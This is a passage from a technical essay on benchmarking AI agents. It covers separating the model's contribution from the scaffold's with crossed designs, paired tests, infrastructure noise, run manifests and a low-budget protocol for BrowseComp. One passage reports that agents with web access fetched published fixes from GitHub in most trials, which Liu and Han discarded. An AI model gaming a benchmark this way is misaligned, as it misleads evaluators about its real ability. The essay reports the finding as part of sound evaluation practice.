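Given the omissions they found, Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that automatic records would help more than stricter peer review. They propose that the scaffold write a small file, called a manifest, at the end of each run. It lists the benchmark version, the scaffold and sampling settings, the date, the cost and the number of failures of each kind. They provide patches of about 30 lines for two open-source agents and a script that checks each manifest for missing entries. The script doesn't check whether entries are plausible, so it would accept a sampling temperature of 999.

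A leaderboard could require the file with each submission and show next to each score which fields the developer filled in. It could also group results that share a benchmark version and a scaffold. This proposal is more practical than most because neither step requires running a model or waiting for developers to agree on a standard.

For BrowseComp, the file would need new entries for the context-management technique, the threshold that triggers it and the score without context management. The present version identifies the software environment by a fingerprint of the container, the packaged software in which the run takes place. That works for coding tasks, but a fingerprint cannot keep the live web constant, so for a search benchmark the file would need to name the search service and list the blocked sites instead.

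In the conference slides *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus recommends publishing the configuration under a version number, repeating the runs and giving confidence intervals, and warns against reporting the best run instead of the average. Hugging Face's June 2026 post *Is it agentic enough?* proposes measuring how much work an agent did as well as whether it succeeded, with every run on identical hardware. For scores with context management, step and token counts would show whether a gain came with a longer search.

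Some developers already publish more than these proposals ask for. The model card for *KAT Coder V2.5 Dev* lists the exact release of Claude Code used for its SWE-bench scores, along with the context size, sampling settings and number of attempts. It also gives each model's score in two scaffolds for a set of command-line tasks. The developers downloaded the rival models and reran them in the same setup instead of copying published figures.

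They ran each model once per benchmark and repeated a test only when they saw an obvious error. This could bias the results, because a surprisingly low score is more likely to look like an error than a surprisingly high one. The method also works only for rivals with public weights. A developer can run a closed model with its own scaffold and search tools through the provider's paid service, but it has to pay for every token. Feng and colleagues might have done this for the proprietary scores they quoted.

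## How to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's

Running several models in one scaffold shows how they compare in that scaffold, but not how much the scaffold adds to each. To measure both, an evaluator has to change the model and the scaffold separately. In a crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold on the same questions, with the same tools, budget and judge. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, notes that comparing agents with different models can't show whether a difference in behaviour comes from the model or the scaffold. It suggests holding the model constant and changing one part of the scaffold at a time, such as how it compacts the history.

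The smallest crossed design tests two models, each with and without context management, which gives four scores. These show each model's gain from context management and the difference between the models in each setting. If the two gains differ, statisticians say that the model and the scaffold interact.

### Iris with and without discard-all

*Iris* used this design to test two models, Iris-mini and Iris-pro, which is about eleven times as large, on four benchmarks. Both models ran with and without discard-all, with the same tools, context limit, turn budget and judging procedure, and made one attempt per question. DeepSearchQA asks for complete sets of answers and is scored by F1, which falls when a response omits correct items or includes wrong ones. The Humanity's Last Exam runs used only the questions without images.

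| Benchmark | Iris-mini, without → with | Iris-pro, without → with | Points for the model | Points for discard-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 64.7 → 82.2 (+17.5) | 72.6 → 88.6 (+16.0) | 7.15 | 16.75 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 72.3 → 84.8 (+12.5) | 76.8 → 85.1 (+8.3) | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| DeepSearchQA | 81.0 → 86.9 (+5.9) | 86.4 → 92.9 (+6.5) | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.2 → 52.3 (+9.1) | 50.8 → 56.4 (+5.6) | 5.85 | 7.35 |

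The last two columns are not from *Iris*. They divide the difference between the lowest and highest score in each row, which on BrowseComp is 88.6 − 64.7 = 23.9 points. There are two ways to get from one score to the other. Changing the model first adds 7.9 points, and discard-all then adds 16.0. Turning on discard-all first adds 17.5 points, and changing the model then adds 6.4. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them:

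model: (7.9 + 6.4) / 2 = 7.15

discard-all: (17.5 + 16.0) / 2 = 16.75

The split describes these BrowseComp results well because the order hardly matters. The two gains differ by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 2.3 points), so the true gains could be equal. This standard error assumes that the team ran all 1,266 questions and that the four scores are independent.

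The split between model and scaffold depends on which models and which technique are compared, so it doesn't show that context management matters twice as much as the model. The model's 7.15 points are the difference between Iris-mini and Iris-pro, and replacing Iris-mini with a much weaker model would probably have made the model's part larger. When the Iris team added retries to discard-all, the scores rose to 85.9% and 90.3%, which puts the model's part at 6.15 points and the scaffold's at 19.45.

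According to *Iris*, the smaller model gains more because it needs more steps to answer the same question and so runs out of context more often. The exception is DeepSearchQA, where Iris-pro gained slightly more. The team uses the same reasoning to explain why scores rose most on BrowseComp. Iris-mini had far more room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, where it started at 43.2%, but those questions depend more on expert knowledge than on long searches. The explanation is plausible, but *Iris* doesn't report how often either model ran out of context on each benchmark. With those figures, the team could have tested it using the identity gain = *p* × (*m* − *u*).

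The results on BrowseComp-ZH may have a different cause. Discard-all reduced Iris-pro's lead from 4.5 points to 0.3, and three of the team's configurations got the same score, 246 correct answers out of 289. At least one of the remaining questions, about the second marriage of a *Game of Thrones* character, appears to have a wrong reference answer. If many of the others are also faulty, both models have reached the benchmark's ceiling, and their nearly equal scores are weak evidence about whether discard-all helps the weaker model more.

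### A pair that has no single split

The masking study by Zhang and colleagues contains a pair of models for which the average is misleading. With the AgentIR retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, the scores were:

| Model | Unmanaged | With masking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 74.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.1 |
| Difference between the models | 16.5 | 4.9 | |

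Averaging the two orders gives 10.7 points to the model and 5.9 to masking. But neither model gained close to 5.9 points from masking, and the difference between the models wasn't close to 10.7 points in either setting. The two models' gains from masking differ by 11.6 points, nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

For this pair, the model's contribution to the score depends on whether the scaffold masks the history. GPT-OSS-120B scores 16.5 points higher than Qwen3.5 with unmasked history and 4.9 points higher with masking. If an evaluator publishes all four scores, readers can find the difference that applies to their setup. Dividing the score between model and scaffold is a reasonable summary only when both models gain about the same amount from masking.

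### Swapping whole scaffolds in coding

Larger crossed experiments on coding benchmarks have usually swapped the entire scaffold, not just its context management. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) and *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) used software issues from SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used longer programming tasks after repairing many of their instructions and grading scripts. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for the same model.

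| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Spread for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 2 to 8 points |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 × 3 | up to 445 | 2 to 9 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 1 to 7.5 points |
| Zhao, Poskitt and Lo | 3 × 6 | 100 | 28 to 44 points |

Liu and Han have the best evidence for small scaffold effects, because they also repeated runs with nothing changed. When they tested seven models on the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffold also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. On the larger task set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds.

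One of their results is directly relevant to context management. Claude Code shortens the history automatically, while mini-SWE-agent leaves it unchanged and stops when the context window is full. Averaged over four models, the two scaffolds' scores differed by 0.2 points. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent filled the window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, but the model also failed most of these tasks in the other two scaffolds. In the identity, *p* was about a quarter and *m* − *u* was close to zero.

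The exceptions go in both directions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't let the model continue a response that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo found much larger effects with three small models. SWE-agent solved 22 of 100 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 51 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Two of the six scaffolds follow fixed stages, and the team had switched off some of the testing steps in those two, which probably widened the spread between scaffolds. But among the other four, the spread was 41 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 32 for Devstral-Small and 9 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Devstral-Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers helped develop the model. The effect was similarly large for a small model in *ANCHOR* (2026), another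 coding benchmark. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, although DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in whether a run succeeded came from each source. Differences between tasks explained 31.7%, the choice of model 2.65%, the choice of scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The other 65% was variation between runs that none of these explain. The model's share was about nine times the scaffold's, but applying the same calculation to the scores in *Pairing Matters* reverses the order, with about 5.4% for the scaffold, 3.3% for the interaction and 0.9% for the model. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds are tested. Two of the three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for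 any scaffold to improve their scores.

Scaffolds differed more in cost and token use than in scores. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost 3% more than the cheapest for one model and three to four times as much for another, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

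Vats and Golev report the largest difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Goose's count works out to about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or a little over 700 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. An agent that resends its instructions and history on every turn is unlikely to use so few tokens, so Goose's counter may leave out repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause but consider the ratio robust. Token accounting caused errors in *Harness or Model?* (2026), whose software applied one scaffold's convention for cached tokens to all three scaffolds in the study. The revised paper had to recalculate every cost.

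### Computing resources and network access

Holding everything else fixed also means giving the agents the same computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six settings for memory and processing power. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

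Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, agents could use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than three points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

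Web-search agents execute less code, so memory should matter less to them. Time limits and slow services could still affect them, and Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, although it hasn't measured this formally. If an evaluator runs every test without context management on Monday and every test with it on Thursday, they could mistake the effect of slower services on Monday for a gain from context management.

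Network access can matter far more than memory in coding tests. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

### Paired tests and reruns

When two settings run on the same questions, an evaluator should compare the answers question by question. Questions that both settings answer correctly, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the managed agent answers correctly, *c* the number that only the unmanaged agent does, and *n* the total. Then:

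gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

For example, suppose that masking corrects 18 answers out of 100 and makes 6 correct answers wrong, about the rate in the masking study for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The gain is 12 points with a standard error of 4.7. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 6.5, and reducing that to 4.7 would take nearly twice as many questions. Liu and Han used McNemar's test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6. If masking made no difference, each of the 24 changed answers would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and such a split would occur about 2% of the time.

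Testing whether two models gain different amounts works similarly. For each question, the evaluator subtracts one model's change from the other's, then averages these differences and finds the standard error of that average. It is about 1.4 times the standard error of a single gain, so the smallest difference a study can detect is also about 1.4 times the smallest single gain it can detect. Liu and Han cite a comparison on GAIA that directly tested for an interaction between model and scaffold and found a statistically significant one.

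The agent's randomness makes a single run unreliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Pairing doesn't remove this problem. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their larger task set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

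For a fixed number of runs, adding questions reduces the total error more than repeating old ones. But at least one setting needs a full rerun, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell how many of the changed answers would have changed even under the same setting.

### Score against tokens or cost

A single pair of scores also doesn't show how the gain depends on the turn budget. Feng and colleagues found that context management can lower the score when the agent has few turns and raise it when the agent has many. Plotting the score against the turn budget, with and without context management, shows where the two curves cross.

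An evaluator can draw such a curve from one set of runs with a large budget. The log records how many tokens the agent used on each question before answering, so the score at a smaller budget is the share of all questions that the agent answered correctly within that budget. Liu and Han rescored their finished runs this way. The method is fair only if the agent gets no information about its budget, since it may answer earlier when told that few tokens remain.

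These curves need the same unit for both settings, and tokens and dollars can give different results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 249,000 tokens in one scaffold and 126,000 in another, but nearly all of the difference was cached text, which costs much less. Context management also changes how much text is cached, so evaluators should record new input, cached input and output separately.

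Even if each agent has only one score and one cost, a chart can show which agents are poor value. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

### What a shared scaffold cannot settle

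HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, is the most ambitious attempt to put models on an equal footing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. When the team read the logs, they found that one scaffold contained leaked benchmark data, and they excluded its results.

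HAL's design assumed that a scaffold that works for one model works about as well for another. In December 2025, the HAL team reported an exception on CORE-Bench, where the shared scaffold was CORE-Agent, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
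| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, in the shared scaffold, CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher in Claude Code. The Opus 4.5 run also cost less in Claude Code, at $87 compared with $169 in CORE-Agent, according to HAL's pages on *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

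Part of the gap may have come from the benchmark. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected faulty tasks, removed shortcuts and added new tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. The difference is three tasks out of 39, and reasoning mode was on only in Claude Code.

The corrected benchmark has an even clearer example of a scaffold that suits one model and not another:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
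|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as good as GPT-5.4. With OpenCode, which is just as neutral, GPT-5.4 is one task ahead, as it is when each model runs in its developer's scaffold. Differences in reasoning settings between some of these runs are unlikely to explain a 49-point gap. Based on the logs, a more likely cause is that GPT-5.4 often read answers from images in CORE-Agent. It did so in 56% of its runs there, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, and agents that resorted to images after the code had failed were right only about half the time.

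Training can create the same problem. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Scores from a shared scaffold can therefore reflect how similar it is to the one a model trained in, as well as how good the model is.

The remedy is to report each model twice, once in a common scaffold and once in the best one its developer offers, with the same limit on tokens or cost. *Harness or Model?* does this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, running each in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one called deepagents. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that measuring frontier ability requires using leading products such as Claude Code, but warns that this makes results harder to reproduce. The common scaffold lets readers compare models under stated conditions, while the developer's scaffold comes closer to showing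 what each model can do. If a model does much worse in the common scaffold than in its developer's, a low rank in the common one is weak evidence that the model itself is poor.

For BrowseComp, the common scaffold could be a plain agent loop, run both with and without discard-all. Kimi K3's entry in the second column would use its developer's method, which summarizes the context at 300,000 tokens.

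### A protocol for a small budget

An evaluator with a few thousand dollars can't run a full grid of models and scaffolds. Two models, one technique and 200 questions are enough to measure a large gain. Such an evaluation would have these steps:

1. Draw the 200 questions at random from BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed documents rule out changes in the web. Fix the window, tools, budget and judge before the first run. Choose the trigger threshold using other questions.
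2. Run both models on every question until they answer or reach the threshold, and save the state of each run that reaches it.
3. Continue each saved run twice, once with the history intact and once with context management. An answer given before the threshold counts in both scores.
4. Run one model in one setting again on all 200 questions, from the beginning, and count how many outcomes change.
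5. Spread the runs for both models and settings over the same days, with the same hardware and time limits.
6. Publish all four scores, the numbers of answers that management corrected and broke, the share of questions that reached the threshold, and the average cost.
7. If money remains, run each model in its developer's scaffold with the same budget.

Steps 2 and 3 save money because the two settings are identical until a run reaches the threshold. They also remove the chance differences that two separate runs would produce on easy questions. Masking in every round still needs two complete runs per question because it changes the history long before any threshold.

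If 30% of questions reach the threshold, the first four steps take 600 runs and 120 extra continuations. At HAL's average of about $1.84 per run, that would cost around $1,300, though long searches with an expensive model could cost several times more.

If context management changes the outcome on about a quarter of the questions, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, and the same chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points between the two models' gains. Most of the gains that developers have reported for discard-all on BrowseComp are large enough to detect with this reliability. To detect a 5-point gain as reliably, the evaluator would need about 800 questions, which is nearly all of BrowseComp-Plus.
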